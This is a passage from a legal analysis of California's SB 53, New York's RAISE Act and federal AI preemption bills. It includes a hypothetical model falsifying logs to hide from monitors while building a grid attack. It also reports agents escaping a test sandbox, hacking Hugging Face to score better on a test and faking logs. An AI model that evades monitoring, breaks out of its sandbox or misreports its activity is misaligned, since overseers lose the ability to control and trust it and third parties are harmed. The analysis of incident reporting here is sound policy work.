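New York copied this provision and added a requirement that developers send the state a copy of each federal report when they file it. Neither state appears to have designated a federal standard yet. The provision covers only incident reports, so a developer would still have to publish a framework under state law even if a federal statute also required one, unless that statute preempted the state's.

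SB 53 also preempts city and county regulation of frontier models. California accepted, for its own cities and counties, the argument AI companies make against state laws, that the burden of many local rules for one model outweighs their benefit. The state can answer that it replaced local rules with a statewide law, while Congress has not passed an equivalent national one.

### Reporting an incident on March 1, 2027

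Both states require developers to report a "critical safety incident" and define the term in the same four ways. Three require actual harm: theft of or tampering with model weights that leads to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk that materializes, or loss of control of a model that kills or injures someone. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring. This counts only if it happens outside a test designed to elicit the deception and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

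Suppose a developer with $2 billion in revenue and customers in both states uses an unreleased model to write software. At 9 a.m. in New York on Monday, March 1, 2027, its security team confirms that the model has been falsifying its activity logs for a week. The model was hiding from the company's monitors that it was building a working attack on the control systems of a regional power grid. No one had told it to do this or was testing it for deception, and no one has been hurt. The incident fits the fourth definition.

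New York requires a report to the office in the Department of Financial Services by 9 a.m. on Thursday, March 4. The 72 hours run from when the company determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. If the team already had convincing evidence at 5 p.m. on Friday, February 26, the report would be due at 5 p.m. on Monday. California allows 15 days from discovery, so the report to the Office of Emergency Services is due by Tuesday, March 16.

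Both states ask for the same information: the date, why the event qualifies, a short plain description, and whether it involved internal use of the model. The company can write one report but has to file it twice, because the reporting section of SB 53, which CounselStack reproduces, does not provide for reports made to other states, and the New York State Legislature gave credit only for federal ones. The practical solution is to meet New York's deadline in both states, since California allows early reporting.

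Now suppose the model had already planted its attack and could black out hospitals within hours. Both laws then give the company 24 hours, until 9 a.m. on Tuesday, to tell an appropriate authority, which can be any law enforcement or public safety agency with jurisdiction. One call to the FBI would probably satisfy both states. A careful company would still file the two ordinary reports, because neither law clearly waives those reports after an emergency call.

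Each state may pass a report on to other government bodies, so New York could tell California about an incident before the company does. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes using an existing platform for financial regulators as a secure channel for this. Sharing would help officials, but the company would still have to file its own report with California.

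### The Hugging Face hack and the limits of the definition

A July 2026 incident had already shown how narrow this definition is. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with the usual safety filters switched off, when AI agents escaped the isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, to do better on the test. OpenAI disclosed the breach itself. At a legislative hearing on August 10, an official from the Office of Emergency Services said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53.

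*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), an analysis of the definition for the Institute for Law & AI, found the answer less certain. Nobody was injured, which left only the deception category. OpenAI's evaluation was designed to elicit hacking, not deception, so the exclusion for tests arguably did not apply. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* described that exclusion as covering the evaluation, which is broader than the statute's wording. In July it was also unclear whether the agents had hidden their actions. Investigators later found that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs, which supports a finding of deception. The hardest element to prove was a materially increased catastrophic risk, because the hack caused limited financial harm.

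Arnold and Llerena mainly object that a company often cannot know whether an event meets these conditions until someone has investigated it, and a report is meant to start that investigation. They would make companies report unexpected behavior that reveals dangerous capabilities or failed safeguards, even when nobody is hurt. This seems right, since reporting places so little burden on a company. OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

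### May one state govern a model sold everywhere?

The constitutional version of the objection that California is setting national policy rests on the dormant Commerce Clause, a doctrine with three tests. Courts infer the doctrine from Congress's power over interstate commerce, so Congress can waive it by authorizing the state laws.

The strictest test concerns discrimination. A state may almost never favor its own businesses over those of other states, and in *City of Philadelphia v. New Jersey* (1978) the Supreme Court struck down New Jersey's ban on dumping garbage from other states. SB 53 easily passes this test because it applies to every frontier developer on the same terms, and several of the largest, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, are based in California.

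A second test is whether a state is controlling business beyond its borders. Connecticut had required beer companies to promise that their prices there were no higher than in neighboring states. In *Healy v. Beer Institute* (1989), the Court struck down the law because it effectively let Connecticut regulate prices in Massachusetts.

The pork producers in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) tried to turn that reasoning into a general rule. Farmers sell the cuts from one pig in many states, so California's rule on pens affected nearly the whole industry. All nine justices rejected the producers' general rule. Justice Gorsuch wrote that the beer cases concerned states seeking an economic advantage for their own consumers, and that many ordinary state laws affect behavior elsewhere. But he left room for challenges to a law that directly regulates transactions with no connection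 to the state.

The remaining test is *Pike*, which weighs a law's burden on commerce against its local benefits. The six justices who kept it in *Ross* split four to two on whether the pork producers had alleged a heavy enough burden. Justice Amy Coney Barrett thought they had, but she agreed with Gorsuch and Thomas that judges cannot weigh economic costs against a moral interest in animal welfare. The producers therefore lost 5–4. Judges might find public safety easier to weigh than animal welfare, so a majority could still apply *Pike* to an AI law.

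### The case against SB 53, and for it

The best argument against SB 53 is that it regulates conduct outside California. xAI does much of its training in Memphis, Tennessee. SB 53 requires the company to publish a safety framework for that work and follow it, even for models it never releases, and California can fine xAI if its Memphis staff violate the framework. A company cannot easily adopt a separate safety process for California, because Californians use the same model as everyone else. New York's RAISE Act applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, but SB 53 has no equivalent clause.

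In *Sam Francis Foundation v. Christie's* (2015), the Ninth Circuit struck down a California requirement that residents pay artists a royalty when they resold art in other states, such as New York. The court held that California could not regulate those sales.

Opponents could add a *Pike* argument based on *Kassel v. Consolidated Freightways* (1981). Iowa had banned 65-foot double trailers from its highways, which forced national trucking companies to drive around the state or use other trucks. The Court struck down the ban because Iowa had only weak evidence that the ban improved safety. California would then have to explain what Californians gain from an incident-reporting rule that did not cover the Hugging Face hack.

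California has good answers. xAI sells Grok to Californians, and a catastrophe that began in Memphis could kill people in Los Angeles, so the conduct is connected to the state. SB 53 lets the company choose its own safety practices. A developer can publish the same framework for the whole country, whereas Iowa's rule forced trucking companies to change their routes or equipment. The burden is probably light, since New York's legislators found that the major developers had already voluntarily adopted published frameworks. Cost estimates based on Colorado's 2024 law do not support the challenge, because that law imposed different duties.

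A court would probably uphold SB 53 against a Commerce Clause challenge. The law is most vulnerable where it lets California fine a company for breaking its own framework in another state, even when the breach doesn't affect any product that Californians use. A judge could avoid that problem by interpreting the law not to cover such breaches. A First Amendment claim like the one xAI made against California's training-data law looks like a greater threat to SB 53, because a framework contains a company's judgments about which risks are catastrophic, and those are more open to dispute than facts about a dataset.

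The lack of lawsuits may reflect how little the laws require. OpenAI wants a tougher version, and the Justice Department has focused on Colorado and Minnesota. New York's act has not yet taken effect, so a challenge could still come after the state first demands registration.

### California's suit against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court over the Hugging Face hack, relying mainly on laws much older than SB 53. The cover of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* lists two statutes but not SB 53. One is the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The other lets public officials act against a public nuisance, which is a condition that harms or endangers a whole community.

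Bonta alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in an environment they could break out of, and missed or ignored signs that agents had already escaped. According to the complaint, the company has admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. He also alleges that OpenAI misled the public by promising strict monitoring, and that it answered subpoenas with little more than material it had already published. According to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Bonta wants a judge to order changes in the company's practices and make it give up profits from the risky ones. An OpenAI spokesperson said the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem every major laboratory had identified.

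The claim that OpenAI misled people is more conventional, and the penalties could exceed anything SB 53 allows. The Unfair Competition Law allows civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, and courts can count misleading communications separately. The nuisance claim is more ambitious. In 2017 a California appeals court upheld a nuisance judgment against companies that had promoted lead paint for homes, but in 2021 Oklahoma's highest court refused to apply nuisance law to a drugmaker's sale of opioids. Bonta will have to show that OpenAI's testing endangers the public at large and not only the companies its agents attacked.

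Other states are using general law too. At least eight had already sued OpenAI over harm they say ChatGPT caused its users. Florida's suit, filed in June, relies on the state's deceptive practices act and on public nuisance, according to the Florida Attorney General. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'* (Barmann, 2026) compares it with Bonta's case. Florida's Republican attorney general and California's Democratic one are making similar legal arguments.

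### Why general law matters to a preemption clause

These suits complicate any federal attempt to displace state AI law. If Congress preempted only state laws that specifically regulate AI, it would displace SB 53 and the RAISE Act, but Bonta's case would continue. He could then win an order controlling how OpenAI tests its models, which SB 53 lets the company decide for itself. A San Francisco judge would be setting safety standards for one developer, and courts in other states could set different ones. Companies that want a single national rule would then face a series of lawsuits instead of two similar statutes.

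Congress could write a broader clause, but its reach would depend on the wording. A ban on state "requirements" for AI development would probably cover the nuisance claim, since the Court held in *Durnell* that a duty enforced through a lawsuit is a requirement. A ban on enforcing a "law or regulation" might preserve common-law nuisance claims, as in the boating case *Sprietsma*, although California has written its nuisance rules into a statute. The claim that OpenAI lied about its safeguards would be harder to preempt, because the duty not to deceive customers applies to every business.

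A preemption clause broad enough to stop all of these suits would also remove remedies that predate AI laws. For example, a company might be unable to recover its losses under state negligence law from the developer of an AI agent that damaged its servers. New York's RAISE Act adds to duties under other laws and does not limit existing remedies, so a developer that files every report on time can still face a suit like California's.

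## The federal bills of 2026

In 2026 members of Congress began drafting both narrow federal statutes, which would leave suits like California's alone, and broad ones, which might end them. Republican leaders had tried in 2025 to suspend state AI laws without replacing them with federal rules, but most of the 2026 proposals would impose federal duties on frontier developers in exchange. None has become law, and by early December no committee appeared to have voted on one.

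Two hypothetical state laws help compare the proposals. The first, a disclosure duty modeled on SB 53, requires any company that has trained a frontier model and has more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish and follow a framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risks. The second, a chatbot rule, requires companies to tell minors that they are talking to a machine, keep sexual content away from them, and direct them to a crisis line if they mention self-harm. It also forbids companies from training a model to simulate romance with minors.

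### The White House framework

Broadband Breakfast reported that the White House's March 20 recommendations called for a "minimally burdensome national standard". The recommendations are a request to Congress, so they have no preemption clause for a court to interpret and no expiry date. EPIC, a privacy group, called them "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems."

The disclosure duty would probably be preempted. Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Irks State Lawmakers Fearing Weaker Rules* (2026) reports that state lawmakers understood the White House to be asking Congress to stop states from enforcing safety and discrimination rules. The chatbot rule would probably survive, because Trump had told the drafters to leave lawful child safety laws alone. If Congress used "minimally burdensome" as a legal test, judges would have to decide how much burden is too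 much, a problem that the Blackburn–Cruz compromise also raised in 2025.

Senator Blackburn, who abandoned that compromise, released her own broad draft in March with a preemption section. Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states* describes it as an attempt to write Trump's December order into law and create "one federal rulebook for AI". Her opposition in 2025 was evidently not to preemption itself.

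### The June draft and the word "development"

On June 4 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026) praises the states' "serious work" but argues that AI's risks "don't stop at state lines". Two days before the draft's release, OpenAI had published a proposal for what it called "reverse federalism", which *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) describes as putting recent and pending state laws into a federal statute.

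The draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *The Great American AI Act* (2026) used the same $500 million revenue threshold as California and New York. Companies above it would have to publish safety frameworks, and could face fines of up to $1 million a day. Twice a year, they would also have to hire a licensed private auditor, called an independent verification organization, to check whether they followed their framework and whether it was good enough. According to IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI*, this is stronger than the state laws but gives no federal agency a veto over a model's release.

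In return, states would lose the power to enforce laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* quotes the ban as covering laws "targeting the development of AI models". Under either wording, the ban's scope depends on what counts as development. The draft would preserve state laws on the use or deployment of models. The federal framework duties would also lapse after three years unless Congress renewed them, so states would regain their power at about the time the federal rules ended.

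Most of the chatbot rule would remain in force under this text, because it governs how a company offers a chatbot to the public. The text would probably preempt the ban on training a model to simulate romance, since training is part of development. A state could pursue the same policy by forbidding companies to offer minors a chatbot that simulates romance, however it was trained.

The disclosure duty is harder to classify. Publishing a safety framework is different from building a model, and part of the framework concerns release, which is deployment. Developers would argue that the framework mainly governs how they test and secure models before anyone uses them. Trahan's office said the bill would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, but Roll Call found nothing in the bill that distinguished this from preempting them. Her office did say the bill would preempt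 California's AB 2013, the training-data law that xAI is challenging.

### What the FRONTIER Act offers

After criticism that the draft displaced too much state law, Obernolte and Trahan announced a narrower bill on July 21. The bill was introduced in the House as H.R. 9925 two days later and sent to two committees, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) imposes duties in three tiers, and companies in a higher tier must also meet the duties of the lower ones.

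| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Report on each new model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Over the past 36 months, more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an outside auditor every year; register |
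| Very large | Over the past 36 months, more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Keep a licensed verification organization to assess whether the company's safeguards are adequate |

The middle tier would reach laboratories that spend billions on models but sell little, which escape the extra duties in California and New York.

The top tier goes further than any of the state laws because an outside auditor would judge the substance of a company's safety measures. The auditor would have to decide whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which is unusually difficult because it means weighing, say, faster drug research against a small chance of mass death.

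The secretary of commerce could also suspend a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A first order would last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only after a new finding. Companies that disobeyed could pay up to $10 million a day, and people who willfully disobeyed could go to prison. States would lose the power to write these rules, but state attorneys general who opt in would receive companies' reports and could sue to enforce the disclosure and auditing duties.

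### "New substantive obligations"

Section 9(b) of the FRONTIER Act bars states from adopting or enforcing any "law, regulation, order, or other requirement" that imposes "new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" in transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing, or incident reporting. The clause has no end date. Like the 2025 moratorium, it addresses the states, but the bill also regulates developers, so a challenge under the anti-commandeering rule would be much weaker.

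The savings clauses preserve four kinds of state law:

- general laws that do not target AI developers
- rules for people and companies that use or deploy AI, as long as they impose no substantive duties on developers in building or releasing models
- laws protecting minors from harms of AI
- rules for state governments' own purchase and use of AI

The chatbot rule would easily survive preemption. Most of it falls outside the three preempted areas, and the clause on minors protects the rest, including the ban on training chatbots for romance. Unlike the clause on deployers, the clause on minors does not exclude duties on developers.

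The sponsors appear to have wanted to displace the disclosure duty. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as targets. But the bill's text is less clear than the summary because of the word "new". If it means "additional to the federal duties", the clause would be a ceiling. It could also mean "later", and then the clause would stop future laws but leave the three existing ones alone.

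The clause is better read to cover existing laws as well as later ones. If it covered only later laws, the ban on adopting them would make the ban on enforcement nearly unnecessary. The sponsors' summary supports the broader reading, but a judge who looks only at the enacted words would give the summary little weight. Congress could remove the doubt by borrowing the phrase "in addition to or different from" from the pesticide statute.

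### Applying *Durnell*

*Monsanto v. Durnell*, the Roundup case, shows how the Supreme Court now reads that phrase. Monsanto won 7–2 because Missouri's duty to warn of cancer went beyond the federally approved label. The justices disagreed about how closely a court should compare the state duty with the federal one.

The same disagreement would arise under the FRONTIER Act. Suppose federal rules require a developer to describe how it tests for dangerous capabilities, and a state also requires it to publish the test scores. Justice Jackson, who dissented in *Durnell*, might describe both as a duty to be open about dangerous capabilities, in which case the state law would survive. Justice Kavanaugh, who wrote for the majority, would probably treat the scores as an added obligation. The FRONTIER Act directs a new under secretary of commerce to set minimum requirements for frameworks within 180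 days. The more detailed those rules are, the harder it would be for a state to argue that its law merely repeats them.

*Durnell* also matters for lawsuits, because the Court treated a duty that juries enforce as a state requirement. If an AI agent escaped its developer's control and shut down a hospital, the hospital might sue because the developer never disclosed that this could happen. Section 9 defines transparency to include disclosures to any "other person", so the claim could fall within the first area. But the savings clause for general laws would probably preserve it, since a duty to warn of dangers applies to every manufacturer. The plaintiff in *Durnell* had no such clause.

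The airbag case *Geier* showed that a savings clause may not be enough to prevent preemption. The FRONTIER Act's savings clauses limit only how courts interpret section 9, so a developer could still argue that a verdict conflicts with another part of the statute. It could do so, for example, if federal rules had required it to keep the disputed information secret.

California's suit against OpenAI relies on general laws, which the bill preserves. But if the state won and the judge ordered OpenAI to hire an outside auditor, OpenAI could argue that the bill preempts this as an "order" imposing a new auditing duty on a developer. The state would reply that the savings clause also covers orders under general laws. That clause, however, covers only orders that do not "target" AI developers, and this one would name OpenAI. A court would have to decide whether "target" refers to the underlying law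 or to the remedy.

### Who counts as a developer

The bill's federal duties apply to frontier developers, but section 9 uses the wider term "artificial intelligence developer". It covers any entity that "builds, designs, codes, produces, trains, or owns" an AI model and excludes an entity that is "solely a deployer". A company that rents a model from OpenAI to run a chatbot is a deployer. A company that downloads a free model and trains it further on its own data may be a developer, and so may one that only owns a model. Broadband Breakfast asks whether the savings clauses would still protect privacy and civil rights law if courts read "developer" broadly.

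If a state extended the chatbot rule to adults and required companies to report to a health agency each time a chatbot encouraged self-harm, the clause on minors would not protect the requirement. The third area covers reports to a state of "safety or security incidents involving an AI model". If "incident" includes self-harm, the state could demand reports from a startup that rents its model but not from a company that trains its own. A judge could avoid this result by using the heading, "Frontier AI incident reporting", to limit the area to catastrophic risks.

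The bill also leaves unclear whether states could require disclosures about small models. A specialized biology model trained with far fewer than 10^26 operations might help someone design a pathogen, and the federal duties would not cover it. Section 9 refers to any "AI model", which suggests that states could not require disclosures about it either. But the bill defines "catastrophic risk" as a risk from a frontier model, so a state could argue that the clause does not cover this danger. The gap in federal coverage could widen as training becomes more efficient, because the under secretary may raise the bill's computing threshold but not lower it.

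### What the clause would leave uncovered

The three areas all concern information (what developers disclose, what auditors check, and what companies report), so section 9 might not preempt a state law that controlled a model directly. It would bar the yearly audits in SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed, but not the bill's kill switch requirement, which is the heavier burden. A developer could still claim that the kill switch obstructs the federal system of emergency orders. The state would have a good answer, because the federal bill makes those orders the exclusive method only for federal officials.

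California's protection for whistleblowers might also survive, since it concerns what employees report rather than what a developer discloses. It matters more than it did in June because, as *Congress moves at tech pace* points out, the FRONTIER Act dropped the earlier draft's protection for whistleblowers across the industry. The bill would let members of the public report safety incidents confidentially, but it would not stop a company from firing an employee who did so.

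The bill does not delay section 9, so states would lose their framework laws as soon as the president signed it, but large developers would have a year to publish their first federal frameworks. During that year a developer could withdraw the framework it had published under SB 53, and neither California nor the federal government could fine it for doing so. Congress could avoid this by letting each state rule continue until the federal one takes effect.

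The bill also doesn't make preemption depend on the federal duties staying in force. If a court struck down the federal disclosure rules under the First Amendment, as xAI wants judges to do with California's, the ban on state rules could remain.

### The Senate draft

In September senators were working on a different bargain, whose terms Reuters learned from four people familiar with the talks (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The bill would create a duty of care requiring developers of the most advanced models to design them with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and a company could challenge that decision in federal court.

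Republican majority leader John Thune, Ted Cruz, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, were negotiating the draft but disagreed over who should run the safety tests. The draft would override state AI laws, clearly including the disclosure duty. Its savings clauses and duration are unknown because the senators had not published a text, and there has been no sign of one since. The chatbot rule may depend on separate legislation, since Cruz had canceled a committee session on AI before the August recess to focus on child safety.

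A federal power to block model releases could displace more state law than the preemption clause. A developer whose model had passed a federal safety test could cite *Riegel* in defending a negligence suit. In that case, federal approval of a catheter barred state claims over its design. The developer's argument would be much weaker if the government had merely chosen not to block the model. In *Sprietsma*, the Supreme Court held that the Coast Guard's decision not to require propeller guards on boats did not preempt state claims.

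### A floor instead of a ceiling

Trahan changed her position after the election. In a new section-by-section document dated November 19, she called for "floor preemption", which would displace only weaker state laws. Broadband Breakfast reported ten days later that the bill's authors were rewriting it to protect stronger state rules. Neither is an amended bill, and it is not clear whether Obernolte, who has sought broad preemption, would accept the change.

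Under a floor, the disclosure duty would survive wherever it demanded more than federal law, but that would not always be easy to decide. A state might require incident reports within 24 hours but define incidents narrowly, while federal law allowed more time but covered more events. A court could compare the two laws as a whole or one provision at a time, and the two methods would often give different answers. The federal health privacy rules, which preserve "more stringent" state laws, list the ways a law can be more stringent, and Congress could do the same.

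A floor would also deny companies much of what they want from a federal law, since they would still have to follow every stronger state rule. It would guarantee a minimum in states that have no frontier law, but the practical gain there might be small because the same few companies sell their models everywhere.

| Proposal and status | Words about state law | Duration | Disclosure duty | Chatbot rule for minors |
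|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House framework, March 20; recommendation to Congress | "Minimally burdensome national standard" | None given | Probably falls | Probably stands |
| Great American AI Act, June 4; discussion draft, since replaced | Laws "specifically regulating the development" of models | Three years | Probably falls; depends on "development" | Stands, except the ban on training |
| FRONTIER Act, July; referred to two House committees | "New substantive obligations" on developers in three areas | Permanent | Probably falls; depends on "new" | Stands |
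| Senate draft, September; no published text | Would override state AI laws | Unknown | Probably falls | Unknown |
| Trahan's proposal, November 19; not yet in a published bill | "Floor preemption" | Unknown | Stands if more protective | Stands |

### Who supports what

Technology companies and venture capital investors praised the White House framework, which would have displaced state safety rules and imposed few burdens on them. They were less united once Congress attached duties. In its blueprint, OpenAI accepted rules like the states' in exchange for uniformity, but industry groups were among the opponents of the June draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The White House was also skeptical of strict requirements on companies (Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026)). A bill that combines duties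 with preemption therefore has to satisfy companies that disagree about how much regulation to accept.

Safety groups mostly wanted the duties without the preemption. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn the current floor of state laws into a federal ceiling. His group ran advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI said a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts".

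The FRONTIER Act does fairly well on Steinhauser's test in its three areas, because it requires outside assessment of the biggest developers and the California and New York laws do not. It does worse over time, because states could not respond in those areas if the federal rules became outdated.

The narrower bill won over some critics. In a statement reproduced by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes independent audits of AI companies, said the bill's "narrower preemption and strong auditing provisions" should inspire confidence. Charlie Bullock, writing for the Institute for Law & AI, had found the June preemption too sweeping but thought a narrower version worth passing. Carson's group, Americans for Responsible Innovation, said in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the new bill improved on the draft, but it still objected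 to the preemption and the missing whistleblower protections.

State legislators have the most direct objection because Congress would replace their laws. Legislators in New York, California and Colorado criticized the White House framework, and Bloomberg Government noted that the framework would also conflict with laws in Republican states. Representative Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, called preemption a "non-starter", so the sponsors could not count on Republican support either.

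Labor groups also opposed the June draft. They had less at stake in its preemption clause than the safety groups did, because most state laws on AI at work regulate how employers use it. The clause would have been more likely to preempt a state duty on the companies that build hiring software. The June draft included provisions for workers, which Trahan presented as one of its main benefits, but none of the FRONTIER Act's nine sections concerns the workforce. The revision therefore dropped provisions that might have attracted union support.

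### What the November elections change

Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026) report in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* that Democrats won both chambers of Congress and will take control in January. They expect the result to bring tougher oversight and possibly a federal standard, but not to end the patchwork of state laws.

The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and its unfinished bills expire with it. If the FRONTIER Act has not passed by then, its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Republicans control the agenda until then, but they have only weeks left, and the Senate's 60-vote threshold still applies.

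The elections will also put Obernolte, who had needed a Democrat to make his bill bipartisan, in the minority and Trahan in the majority. Most of her Democratic colleagues opposed the 2025 attempts at preemption, and she called for a federal floor two weeks after the elections. Democratic committee chairs can keep a broad preemption bill from reaching a vote, and Republicans will no longer be able to use the budget procedure they tried in 2025.

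But Democrats can't pass a floor on their own. They will need Republican votes to end debate in the Senate, and then either President Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers to override his veto. Trump wants fewer state rules, and a floor would leave the strictest ones in force. Democrats have reason to refuse the ceiling he would prefer, since state laws stay in force if Congress passes nothing.

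That makes a compromise on a few subjects more likely than a general AI statute. The FRONTIER Act's three areas are the most likely subjects, because both parties have accepted federal duties there and the state laws are already similar. The remaining dispute is whether a state could go further than the federal requirements.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, two days before the new Congress begins. Any federal replacement after that would have to displace a law that companies are already following.
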